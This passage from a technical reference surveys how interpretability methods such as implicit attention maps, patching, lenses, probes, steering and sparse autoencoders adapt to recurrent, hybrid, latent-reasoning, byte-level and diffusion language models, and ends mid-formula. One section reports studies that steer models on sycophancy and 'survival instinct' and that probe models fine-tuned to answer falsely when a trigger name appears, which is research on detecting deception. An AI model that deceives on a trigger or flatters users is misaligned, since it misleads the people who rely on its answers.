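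Comparing two prompts takes more care, because inserting a single token near the start of a prompt changes which tokens are grouped together from there on. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a related problem that arose when the model checked several possible continuations at once. Continuations with the same beginning produced different compressed entries after they diverged, so the software had to keep each continuation's entries separate. A researcher who copies an entry from one run to another also replaces information about several tokens at once.

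*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* removes the overlap between groups, but in the upper 20 of its 40 layers, the entries for distant tokens all come from the residual stream at layer 20. An attention weight on a distant position in layer 30 therefore applies to what that position contained ten layers earlier. If a researcher patches that position at layer 25, only the sliding windows can carry the change to later tokens. Some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection of which entries to read, so the repeated selection is not independent evidence that those entries matter.

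### Unrolling a recurrence

The simplest recurrent layer keeps one number, h, as its memory:

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t

y_t = c_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, a_t sets how much of the old memory survives, b_t scales what the layer writes and c_t scales what it reads. Starting from an empty memory and substituting the first equation into itself gives

y_t = Σ_(s≤t) c_t · (a_t a_(t−1) … a_(s+1)) · b_s · x_s

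The factor in front of x_s plays the part of an attention weight from position t to position s. Together these factors form an implicit attention matrix. If a is always 0.5 and b and c are 1, the fourth output is

y_4 = 0.125 x_1 + 0.25 x_2 + 0.5 x_3 + x_4

The token three steps back has an implicit weight of 0.125. Without a softmax, the weights don't have to sum to one. Here the four weights add up to 1.875, so 0.125 isn't the token's share of the total. Weights can also be negative if b or c is negative.

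In Mamba, a, b and c depend on the current token. If the third token sets a_3 to zero, the first two tokens get a weight of zero in y_4, while the third keeps its weight of 0.5. The matrix correctly shows that nothing from the first two tokens survived, but it doesn't show that the third token erased them. A different third token might have preserved them. Softmax attention maps have a similar gap, since they don't show which earlier tokens influenced a key.

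### Attention maps for Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write Mamba's recurrence separately for each channel, which is one coordinate of the layer's internal vector. Each channel has a memory of N numbers instead of one. For channel e, the implicit weight from position t to an earlier position s is

α_e(t,s) = Σ_n C_(t,n) · (A_(t,e,n) … A_(s+1,e,n)) · B_(s,e,n)

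where A, B and C correspond to a, b and c above. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso credit Ali and colleagues with extracting hidden attention matrices from Mamba. To draw such a map, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, records A, B and C, and computes this weight for every pair of positions.

An attention head has one map because it multiplies every component of a position's value vector by the same weight. The state in each Mamba channel decays at a different rate, so each channel has its own map. A model with 48 layers of 2,048 channels has 98,304 maps, compared with 144 for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. Averaging over the channels gives one map per layer, but weights of 0.4 and −0.4 in two channels then average to zero, as if there were no connection.

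The columns of these maps don't quite correspond to tokens either. Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer applies a convolution that mixes each position with the three before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that in one important layer this convolution moved information about names forward by one position. An implicit attention map of that layer could therefore highlight the word after a name even though the information came from the name itself.

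### When a new write erases an old one

Many recent recurrent layers use linear attention, whose memory is a matrix S. *HydraHead* (2026) gives its basic form:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Unrolling the recurrence gives y_t = Σ_s (k_s · q_t) v_s, so the implicit weight on each value is the dot product of its key and the query, as in ordinary attention before the softmax. But without a softmax the weights are less sharply focused, and stored values interfere with each other. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls this interference the main failure that later designs try to fix.

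DeltaNet fixes it with the delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

The bracket contains the new value minus what the memory already returns for that key. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as writing only the prediction error. β_t sets the strength of the write. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, also shrinks the old memory by a learned factor at each step. According to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), this lets the model clear outdated information quickly, whereas DeltaNet can update only one key-value pair at a time.

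Suppose a layer stores v_1 under a key of length one and then stores v_2 under the same key. When a query matches the key, plain linear attention returns v_1 + v_2. The delta rule at full strength returns only v_2, because the second write removes v_1 before adding v_2. The table shows the implicit weights for this example and two others.

| Keys and query | Rule | Weight on v_1 | Weight on v_2 |
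|---|---|---|---|
| Both keys equal the query | Linear attention | 1 | 1 |
| Both keys equal the query | Delta, full strength | 0 | 1 |
| Both keys equal the query | Delta, half strength | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Keys (1,0) and (0.6,0.8), query (0,1) | Linear attention | 0 | 0.8 |
| Keys (1,0) and (0.6,0.8), query (0,1) | Delta, full strength | −0.48 | 0.8 |

An implicit matrix exists for the delta rule too, because the output is still a weighted sum of values once the keys and strengths are fixed. But its entries no longer measure how well the query matches each key. In the last row, the query is orthogonal to the first key, yet v_1 has a weight of −0.48. The second key partly overlapped with the first, so the second write subtracted some of v_1 in a direction that the query reads. The weight on a token's value can depend on every key that the layer has written since that token. The matrix gives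 the correct output, but that doesn't justify reading it as a record of which tokens the layer looked up.

### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first broad test of existing methods on these models. It compared Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design based on a form of linear attention, with transformers of similar size. It left out a hybrid model because that model contained attention layers.

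The steering experiments used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and "survival instinct". Each steering vector was calculated in the usual way, as the difference between average residual vectors. The largest change in probability was 0.15 for Mamba 2.8b and 0.2 for BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text. For several behaviours, steering had little or no effect on either model. RWKV-v5 7b responded to steering less than Llama 2 but more consistently. These figures come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, so they overstate the effect a researcher would get by choosing a layer in advance.

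Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent memory, which has no counterpart in a transformer. They computed the same difference of averages for the memory and added it there. This also changed the models' behaviour, but steering the memory and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest this is because a change to the residual stream already alters the memory. In one demonstration, they added a "use French" vector to RWKV's memory just before its answer, and the model generated a story in French. A vector added once to the memory can continue to influence later tokens, whereas researchers normally add a residual steering vector again at every token.

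They next trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models and RWKV-v4 3b. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, both lenses returned the input tokens, a fault expected in models with tied embeddings.

For the probing test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely when a prompt mentioned "Bob" and truthfully when it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob". The better probes predicted the true answer with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Probes could therefore recover information about the right answer from Mamba's residual stream even when the model gave the wrong one. The transformer gave similar results.

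### Why readouts between layers transferred

Mamba and RWKV keep the pre-norm layout, so each layer still computes x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l, and only the contents of F_l have changed. The unrolled sum has the same form whether F_l gathers information from earlier tokens through attention or through a recurrent memory. Paulo and colleagues make this point about the tuned lens, which they say depends conceptually only on pre-norm residual blocks. Steering vectors and linear probes depend on even fewer architectural assumptions.

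The successes are therefore little evidence about methods that depend on attention, which these experiments did not test. The architecture does not determine whether training makes early vectors readable, but the lens results suggest that training does this in recurrent models too. Barez and colleagues say attempts to adapt interpretability methods to Mamba and RWKV have had "varying success". They list as open questions how these models store information in their memories and how to trace causal effects through memory updates.

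### The indirect-object task in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested circuit methods, which depend more on how information moves. They gave Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, prompts that named three friends and then described two of them giving a necklace to someone. The correct answer was the third friend's name, which the model gave about 96% of the time.

The first test replaced the input to one layer at one token position with its value from a corrupted prompt. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The second test set each layer's output to zero and identified the same two layers. Neither test shows whether a layer moves information between tokens or only changes it at its current position.

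In GPT-2, a researcher could test whether a layer moves information between tokens by blocking its attention. A Mamba layer has two ways to move information between tokens, a convolution followed by a recurrence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore fed a layer's convolution corrupted inputs at every position, which kept the original prompt's information out of both. They blocked all the layers this way, then unblocked them one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of unblocked layers. The model can't do the task without layer 0, but 82% of the sets excluded it, so the model usually doesn't need that layer to move names between tokens. The procedure blocks only information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts, so the blocked layers may still have moved information common to both.

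The researchers used path patching to study connections between layers. It works without modification because Mamba's residual stream is still a plain sum. They also found sparse circuits with both edge attribution patching and ACDC. One of these circuits could do the task with layer 39 left uncorrupted only at the final token, which suggests that the layer writes its result there.

The recurrent model's circuit is less detailed than the one for GPT-2 small, which assigned roles to single attention heads. Most of its parts are whole layers, although the ACDC run separated each layer's convolution, gate and recurrence input. The automatic methods also don't explain what the parts do. The experiments used one small model and single-token names, so they show that circuit discovery can run on a recurrent model, but not that it explains one as well as it explains a transformer.

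### Editing facts and tracing relevance

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) located and edited facts in Mamba with ROME, a method first developed for transformers. ROME looks for the place where a model recalls a fact and then changes one weight matrix W there. In simplified form, for a key k of length one that stands for the subject and a new value v, the edit is

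W′ = W + (v − W k) kᵀ

After the edit, W′k equals v. This has the same form as a full-strength write under the delta rule, except that it permanently changes the weights rather than updating a temporary memory. ROME also adjusts the direction of the change to disturb other keys less. The edit needs a matrix that maps one vector to another, which Mamba's layers have, and it does not use attention weights. A successful edit shows that changing the matrix can change the answer, but the model may normally retrieve the fact elsewhere.

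Layer-wise relevance propagation needs more adaptation, because Mamba repeatedly multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. In 2024, Jafari and colleagues proposed rules for Mamba, called MambaLRP. A simple rule treats a, b and c in the recurrence as constants, which makes the output a weighted sum of the inputs. In the earlier example with four inputs of 1, the output is 1.875, and the token three steps back receives 0.125/1.875, or about 7% of the relevance. The rule conserves total relevance but, like the implicit attention matrix, gives a token no credit for making the layer forget or keep information.

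### What recurrent layers do in hybrid models

The 2024 experiments used models with no attention layers. Most large recurrent models released since then are hybrids, and researchers long assumed that their attention layers were responsible for looking things up in the text. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested this on Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax attention layer, and on IBM's Granite 4.0, which has 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers.

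Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts that listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then asked for the value of one key. They first decoded the model's intermediate state after each layer, which is equivalent to applying the logit lens. The correct value scored no better than chance until layer 19, an attention layer. At the final position, 83% of that layer's attention went to the pair containing the requested key.

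That map correctly shows where the model found the answer, but not how layer 19 selected the right pair. To find out, the researchers transplanted the output of each group of three recurrent layers, at the final position only, from a prompt that asked about another key. Transplanting the output of the group just before layer 19 made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. No other group had any effect. Further tests indicated that this group mainly sets the query that the attention layer uses to look up the answer. Transplanting the group's recurrent memory also redirected the answer.

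Ablation alone could have missed this. Switching off the same three recurrent layers cut layer 19's attention to the right pair from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because two later attention layers recovered the answer. The logit gap between the right value and a wrong one did fall by about half, from 23.8 to 11.6. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks this redundancy, switching off the corresponding layers lowered accuracy to 13%.

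Switching off the first three recurrent layers of the 9-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy to 1%. Zeng and colleagues restored it to 100% by replacing the recurrent parts of these layers with a linear map that processes each token separately. For this task, the layers needed to transform each token but not to move information between tokens, much like layer 0 in Mamba-370m. Their recurrence matters for other tasks, since the model with the linear map had a perplexity of 44.7 on ordinary text, compared with 10.6 for the intact model.

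This result also helps to interpret a comparison in *What Broke & Why*, where removing Qwen3.5's recurrent layers multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000 and removing its attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The model has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and in the experiments on the 9-billion-parameter model, switching off the recurrent parts of just the first three recurrent layers raised perplexity about a hundredfold. The comparison shows that the model depends heavily on its recurrent layers, but not that they carry most of the information between tokens.

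Zeng and colleagues also replaced the query-setting layers in Granite with those from Qwen3.5-9B. Retrieval accuracy recovered to 92–94% without any change to either model's weights, although Granite uses Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. This is evidence that two recurrent designs can have similar mechanisms even when their implicit attention matrices follow different formulas. In larger Qwen3.5 models, several groups of recurrent layers set queries, each for a different attention layer. These results come from a simple lookup task with single-token keys and values, which might use clearer mechanisms than ordinary text does.

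### Patching a memory that has no positions

In an attention layer, a researcher can replace the key and value of one token without changing the others. A recurrent memory has no separate slot for each token, so replacing it replaces everything the layer has stored about the text so far. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts that differed only in the key each prompt asked about. This isolated the information that a researcher would isolate in a transformer by choosing token positions.

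A researcher can cut the connection from one token to one later output by running the recurrence a second time without that token's write and using the resulting memory only for that output. In the scalar example with four inputs of 1, cutting the first token's connection to y_4 lowers y_4 from 1.875 to 1.75 and leaves y_2 and y_3 unchanged.

With the delta rule, the measured effect of removing a write depends on whether the researcher recomputes later writes or freezes them. In the repeated-key example, the memory originally returned v_2. If the researcher removes the first write and lets the layer recompute the second, the memory still returns v_2. If the researcher freezes the second write at its recorded value, v_2 − v_1, the memory returns v_2 − v_1 instead. A researcher who froze the write would conclude that the first token had a large effect, even though the layer had erased that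 token's value.

### Grades without explicit routing

The grades below cover only the change in how positions exchange information. Methods applied to DeepSeek-V4 also need the adaptations for mHC. In a hybrid, the recurrent column applies only to the recurrent layers. The grades for attribution graphs, relevance propagation under compressed attention, and parameter decomposition follow from the formulas and still need testing on trained models.

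| Method family | Compressed attention | Recurrent state | What the researcher must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Direct logit attribution to layers | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Direct logit attribution to source tokens | Adapted | Adapted | Use the recorded averaging weights or the implicit weights |
| Attention maps | Adapted | Undefined | Divide each entry among its tokens |
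| Implicit matrix read as an attention map | Not needed | Unjustified | |
| Ablating or patching a whole component | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Path patching between layers | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Path patching between positions | Adapted | Adapted | Patch groups of tokens, or rerun the recurrence |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Transcoders for MLPs | Unchanged | Unchanged if the model has MLPs | |
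| Attribution graphs | Adapted | Adapted | Hold the selection, averaging weights or gates fixed |
| Linear probes and causal abstraction | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Steering vectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Integrated gradients | Adapted | Unchanged | Hold the selected entries fixed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Adapted | Adapted | Add rules for averaging, gates and recurrence |
| Training-data attribution | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
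| Parameter decomposition | Unchanged | Adapted | Include the convolution and forgetting parameters |

Transcoders are trained to reproduce the output of an MLP, and the original Mamba has no MLPs. Each of its layers combines the convolution, recurrence and gate in one block, whose output depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. A transcoder that took only the current token's vector as input couldn't reproduce that output because it would lack the information carried over from earlier tokens. The hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied do have separate MLPs, which transcoders can replace as usual.

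An attribution graph for a Mamba layer would have to hold other values fixed besides the implicit weights. Between the convolution and the recurrence, the layer applies silu(x) = x · sigmoid(x), which isn't linear. Holding the sigmoid factor at its recorded value makes this step linear, and the gate after the recurrence has to be held fixed too. The graph's edges would then add up exactly, but they would omit every effect a token has by changing what the layer keeps, discards or lets through.

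## What happens when internal positions do not correspond to tokens?

Recurrent memories and compressed attention entries hold information about several tokens at once, but the models that use them still pass one vector per token from layer to layer. Other designs have internal positions that correspond to no word, to a run of characters whose length varies, or to a word the model has not yet generated.

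Interpretability methods use token positions in three ways. Patching matches two prompts position by position. Researchers name a sparse feature by looking at the tokens that activate it, and lenses decode a vector into words from the vocabulary. A model's design can prevent one of these uses without affecting the others.

### When two prompts have different lengths

Matching positions can fail even in an ordinary transformer. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "Mary" whole but splits "Siobhan" into "Si", "ob" and "han".

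| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | When | Mary | and | John | went | to |
| Prompt B | When | Si | ob | han | and | John |

Copying the activation at position 4 from prompt B into prompt A replaces the activation for "John" with one for the end of "Siobhan". Every later word is also offset by two positions between the prompts, so we can learn little about the effect of changing the name from this measurement.

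The usual workaround is to use only single-token names, which excludes most real names and many facts. Another is to match only the last token of each name, since in a left-to-right model this position has access to the whole name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) uses the same prompt in both runs and adds random noise to the name's embeddings in one. The positions then match exactly, but as in the earlier example with numbers, noise tests something different from a swap. *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of all the name's tokens when building an edit. This yields one vector for a name of any length but loses the differences between the tokens.

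### Positions that hold a thought instead of a word

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Latent-reasoning models replace some of this text with vectors. Let h_t be the final-layer vector at position t, and e_(t+1) the input vector at the next position. An ordinary model decodes h_t into a token and looks up that token's embedding. Two latent-reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, skip the token:

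Coconut: e_(t+1) = h_t

CODI: e_(t+1) = MLP(h_t)

where the MLP is a small trained network. A marker starts this mode, the model runs through a fixed number of such positions (six in the experiments below), and a second marker returns it to ordinary text. We call these positions "thoughts" here.

A logit lens still produces a list of words at a thought, even at the final layer. But the model never outputs a word there, so the list isn't a prediction that the model uses. The vector becomes the next input, and nothing in the architecture requires it to stay readable through the unembedding.

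In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether the thoughts affect the answer. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic word problems and two sets of logic puzzles, then cut the thoughts short by inserting the end marker early. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any thoughts, whereas models that wrote out their steps needed 47–98% of those steps. Decoding the thoughts on those puzzles would therefore mean explaining vectors that the models rarely need to reach their answers.

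The arithmetic problems did require some thoughts, so the researchers decoded those. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top decoded entries included the two products, 30 and then 40, followed by their sum, 70. To test this at scale, the researchers searched the top ten tokens at each thought, working backwards from the answer, for a complete correct solution in which each number appeared before the result that depends on it.

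For problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 small answered correctly, the search found a solution in 65% of cases, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% with the question's numbers but only 8–17% without them, because their thoughts mostly contained results and not the numbers that went into them. Even with ten words per thought to choose from, the search rarely found solutions by chance. When the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, they found at least one in only 2–8% of cases.

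A second procedure, which doesn't need a known solution, treats the top whole number decoded at each thought as the result of a step and looks for an operation on earlier numbers that produces it. It then changes one of those earlier numbers in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran it on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and all single tokens, because a number split into several tokens can't appear as one decoded entry. With three checks per step, the Coconut version of GPT-2 small had a fully verified solution for 93% of its correct answers when at least one check per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did.

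These checks change the question but do not directly change the thoughts. They show that the decoded numbers respond to the question in the right way, but not that the model uses those numbers, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Both designs also learn from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble written steps. A model that developed latent reasoning without such solutions might be much harder to decode.

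### Reading a thought and replacing it

Patching a thought doesn't require a word for it, and thoughts match by number because every run has the same count. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used both decoding and patching on a small CODI model with three layers and six thoughts. The task was to compute

s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, for example, s_2 is 13 and the answer s_3 is 66, or 16 after subtracting 50. The question was whether the model computes s_2 as an intermediate step.

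Decoding suggested that it does, and that it keeps s_2 throughout. A linear probe recovered s_2 almost perfectly at all six thoughts, and the logit lens gave s_2 an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

The results of three interventions were more complicated. In the patching test, the researchers changed x_2 and restored the original vector at one position. In the swap test, they inserted a vector from a problem with the same x_3 but a different s_2, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. In the third test, they let the answer position attend to only one position at a time among the thoughts and both markers.

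| Position | Accuracy restored by patching | Answers changed to the other problem's by swapping | Accuracy with only this position open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Up to 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | About 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | About 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The start marker has a large effect because its final vector becomes the input to the first thought, and so influences all six thoughts. The marker has almost no direct effect on the answer position (last column).

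At thoughts 5 and 6, s_2 is easy to decode, but replacing the vector changes nothing. The answer position can still use thought 6, since accuracy is 28% when every other thought is blocked, compared with 3.8% when all are blocked. The patching and swap tests left the earlier thoughts unchanged, so the answer position could still read from them. The late copies of s_2 are therefore probably redundant, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

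Decoding can also fail because the model never computed the intermediate result. On problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results. A possible explanation is that some steps erase most of the earlier history, so a model can often do well by following only the last few steps. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five different results. With the prime modulus 41, where no input erases the earlier history, accuracy fell sharply and the lens decoded no late intermediate result from the thoughts. The most likely reason is that the model had not computed one.

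The thought at a given position can also serve different functions in different problems. In a five-step problem, s_4 was readable at the early thoughts, and s_5 only towards the end. Matching thoughts by number is therefore safe between problems of the same form, but doubtful when the number of steps differs.

### Models that choose their own segments

Byte-level models read text as bytes, which for English are single characters, and have no fixed vocabulary of words. Running a large network on every byte would be slow, so some of these models group bytes into segments. A small encoder reads the bytes, a large inner network processes one vector per segment, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

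The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate small model to measure how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new segment where the uncertainty is high. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, learns the boundaries together with the rest of the network. It computes

p_t = ½ · (1 − cos(q_t, k_(t−1)))

where q_t and k_(t−1) are linear maps of the encoder's vectors for the current byte and the previous one. A new segment starts when p_t is at least ½, which happens when the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

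The consequences below are this reference's own deductions from the two designs. Suppose a model divides "Mary and John" into three segments but "Xiao and John" into four, because "Xiao" is harder for it to predict. Both names have four letters, so the bytes line up but the segments don't. A researcher can impose the boundaries from one run on the other, or patch in the encoder, where each position is still a byte. Imposing boundaries makes the comparison clean but leaves out any effect the name has by moving a boundary, much as freezing attention weights leaves out any effect an input has by changing those weights. In H-Net, a patch in the encoder can itself move boundaries.

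Labelling features is easier because each segment covers a known stretch of text, so a researcher can list the stretches that activate a feature most strongly. These stretches may be awkward, since the model can divide the same word differently in different sentences.

Methods that decode internal vectors into text are affected most, because the inner network's vectors have no unembedding of their own and the decoder's unembedding scores only single bytes. A logit lens in the decoder might return "M" but not "Mary". A researcher could instead feed an intermediate inner vector to the decoder and have it generate a few bytes. But the decoder also receives the encoder's vectors for the bytes so far and may complete a familiar word from those alone. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the decoder gets an inner vector from unrelated text.

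Byte output also complicates scoring in patching experiments. "Mary" and "Mark" share their first three bytes, so the next-byte logits can't distinguish them at the start of the name. The researcher has to add up the log-probabilities of all the bytes in each name.

### Diffusion models add a time index

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens after the prompt. It predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps some of the predictions, and runs again on the partly filled text until no masks remain. Attention works in both directions, so the prediction at each position can depend on the tokens after it. The two most studied models are LLaDA-8B, which was trained as a diffusion model from scratch, and Dream-7B, which was initialized with the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5.

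Each position still belongs to one token of text, but identifying a vector now requires its layer, its position and its denoising step (which of the repeated runs it comes from). There is also no single next-token prediction to use for direct logit attribution or as the score in a patching experiment. An analyst has to choose a masked position and a step, and the model may fill a different position at that step.

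The logit lens also needs to be restricted to masked positions, because training rewards predictions only there. A list of tokens decoded at a masked position can still be read as the model's provisional prediction, but a list decoded where a word is already visible may not reflect a prediction.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of both models, with one set for masked positions and another for visible ones. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors well, and a language model could often predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it. At a masked position, though, the activating token is always the mask, so a useful label has to come from the surrounding text or from the word the model later puts there.

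Inserting a dictionary's early-layer reconstruction into Dream sometimes lowered the prediction loss, but this effect was weak or absent in Qwen2.5. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss means that the dictionary changed the computation, perhaps by removing noise. It does not prove that the dictionary describes the original computation.

The feature labels can also go out of date. In an ordinary language model that reads from left to right, the vectors at a past token don't change as more text appears. *DLM-Scope* tracked Dream on 800 mathematical word problems over 128 steps and found that the active features at a position kept changing in deep layers after the word there was fixed. The changes were larger when Dream first filled the positions it was most confident about than when it filled positions in random order. Accuracy was 56–59% with the confidence-based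 order and 8% with the random order. A claim that a feature is active on a word therefore needs to specify the step.

Steering works if the researcher repeats it. The same team added a feature's direction at each of 30 steps. At the deepest layer they tested, this raised the target concept's score by up to 0.33 in Dream, compared with 0.03 in Qwen2.5. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a position in Dream can be steered 30 times. At one of the middle layers, Qwen2.5 had the better overall score. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), diffusion models have another advantage, which is that they can express an added concept wherever it fits in the text instead of in the next word.

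### Where does a diffusion model recall a fact?

In ordinary transformers, causal tracing (a form of activation patching) often locates factual recall in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the fact's subject. Two studies of diffusion models appear to contradict each other about whether causal tracing finds the same site in those models.

Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 respectively. They added noise to the subject, restored the original activations at one position over a few neighbouring layers, and measured the answer's probability at the first masked position. All four models showed the familiar site, but the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

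Yao and colleagues conclude that the site disappears in diffusion models. In LLaDA, they added noise to the subject at all eight steps, restored the original activations at one layer and one step, and measured the answer's probability at later steps. The effect was strongest in layers 8–19 at steps 1 and 2 when they restored the whole residual stream. Restoring attention or MLPs alone had little effect. But they restored all the subject's tokens together, so the experiment compares layers and steps and can't show that one token position has stopped mattering. They also averaged over only eight facts and restored one layer at a time, whereas Park and Jo restored several because single MLPs have small effects. The two sets of results are compatible, and the evidence for a shared site is better than the evidence against it.

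Their experiment shows what the time index adds. After a patch, the model may fill in different words in a different order, so later steps of the patched and original runs work from different texts. The measured effect includes these changes unless the researcher imposes the original words and order.

An edit can fail for a related reason when its answer is longer than one token. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", Park and Jo first fitted the edit with both words masked. But during generation, the model fills in one word first and then predicts the other from partly filled text, which the fitting had not included. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well as in ordinary models, but those with longer answers failed much more often until the researchers added partly filled texts to the fitting. The standard test set rarely exposes this problem because about 98% of its answers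 are single tokens for LLaDA.

The same site may still hold different contents. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, masked the subject in LLaDA instead of adding noise, then restored parts of the network. Restoring MLPs 1–8 recovered 78% of the lost probability, and also restoring the attention output of layer 0 raised this to 94%. They then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attending only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for", preserved 84% of that layer's effect, while attending only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%.

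The vector at "Messi" therefore already contains part of the question after the first layer. This can't happen in an ordinary transformer when the relation comes after the name. If a researcher patches that position between two differently worded questions, the patch transfers the wording along with the person. Even though the positions match, the researcher can't make the usual assumption that the patch replaces only the subject.

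### Grades without one position per token

The grades for latent reasoning and diffusion are based partly on the experiments above, which cover lenses, probes, patching, steering and sparse autoencoders. The remaining grades follow from the designs. "Latent reasoning" here refers only to the latent thoughts, since the rest of such a model is an ordinary transformer.

| Method family | Latent reasoning | Learned byte segments | Masked diffusion | What the researcher must change |
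|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit and tuned lenses | Unjustified | Adapted | Adapted | Let the decoder write bytes; read masked positions at a stated step |
| Jacobian lens | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | Differentiate through the thoughts, or to bytes or masked positions |
| Direct logit attribution | Unchanged for the answer | Adapted | Adapted | Trace segments through the decoder; choose a position and step |
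| Attention maps within a layer | Unchanged | Adapted | Adapted | List each segment's text; make one map per step |
| Ablating or patching a component | Unchanged | Adapted | Adapted | Fix the boundaries; choose the steps |
| Path patching and circuit discovery | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | Treat each thought or step as a separate run |
| Training sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and transcoders | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adapted | Train on partly masked text |
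| Labelling features by activating tokens | Undefined | Adapted | Adapted | Use stretches of text, or the word that later fills the mask |
| Attribution graphs | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | Add the links between thoughts; fix the boundaries; draw one graph per step |
| Linear probes and causal abstraction | Unchanged | Adapted | Adapted | Choose matching segments or steps |
| Steering vectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adapted | Add the vector at every step |
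| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation | Unchanged | Adapted | Adapted | Fix the boundaries; treat each step separately |
| Training-data attribution | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adapted | Average the loss over many random masks |
| Parameter decomposition | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adapted | Train on partly masked text |

When a feature is active on a thought, researchers have no token to label it with, but they can still describe it by the problems that activate it or by what happens when they suppress it.

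Path patching needs to be adapted for latent-reasoning models because each thought's final layer feeds the next thought's first layer. A head in layer 3 at thought 1 can therefore influence a head in layer 1 at thought 2, which ordinary circuit diagrams rule out within a single run. In Coconut, the connection between thoughts carries the same sum of component outputs that direct logit attribution decomposes. CODI adds an MLP to this connection, which breaks the sum, so an analyst would need a transcoder or another linear substitute to continue the decomposition.

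## What happens when depth or the set of active components varies?

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times at one position, whereas latent-reasoning models feed a final vector back into the network at a new position. Mixture-of-experts models keep a fixed number of layers but run only some of their components on each token. In looped and mixture-of-experts models, naming a component therefore doesn't specify whether or how many times it runs on a given token.

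### What a fixed stack of layers provides

Fixed depth lets researchers compare prompts layer by layer. Curth and colleagues did this with their family stories and found that in several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to find correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The comparison is meaningful because a given layer, such as layer 20, applies the same weights to both stories and has the same number of layers after it.

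A fixed stack also has a last layer, which the tuned lens uses as its training target and the Jacobian lens uses as its endpoint. The stack's components form a finite graph without cycles, which path patching requires.

A looped transformer computes

h_t = f(h_(t−1)), for t = 1, …, T

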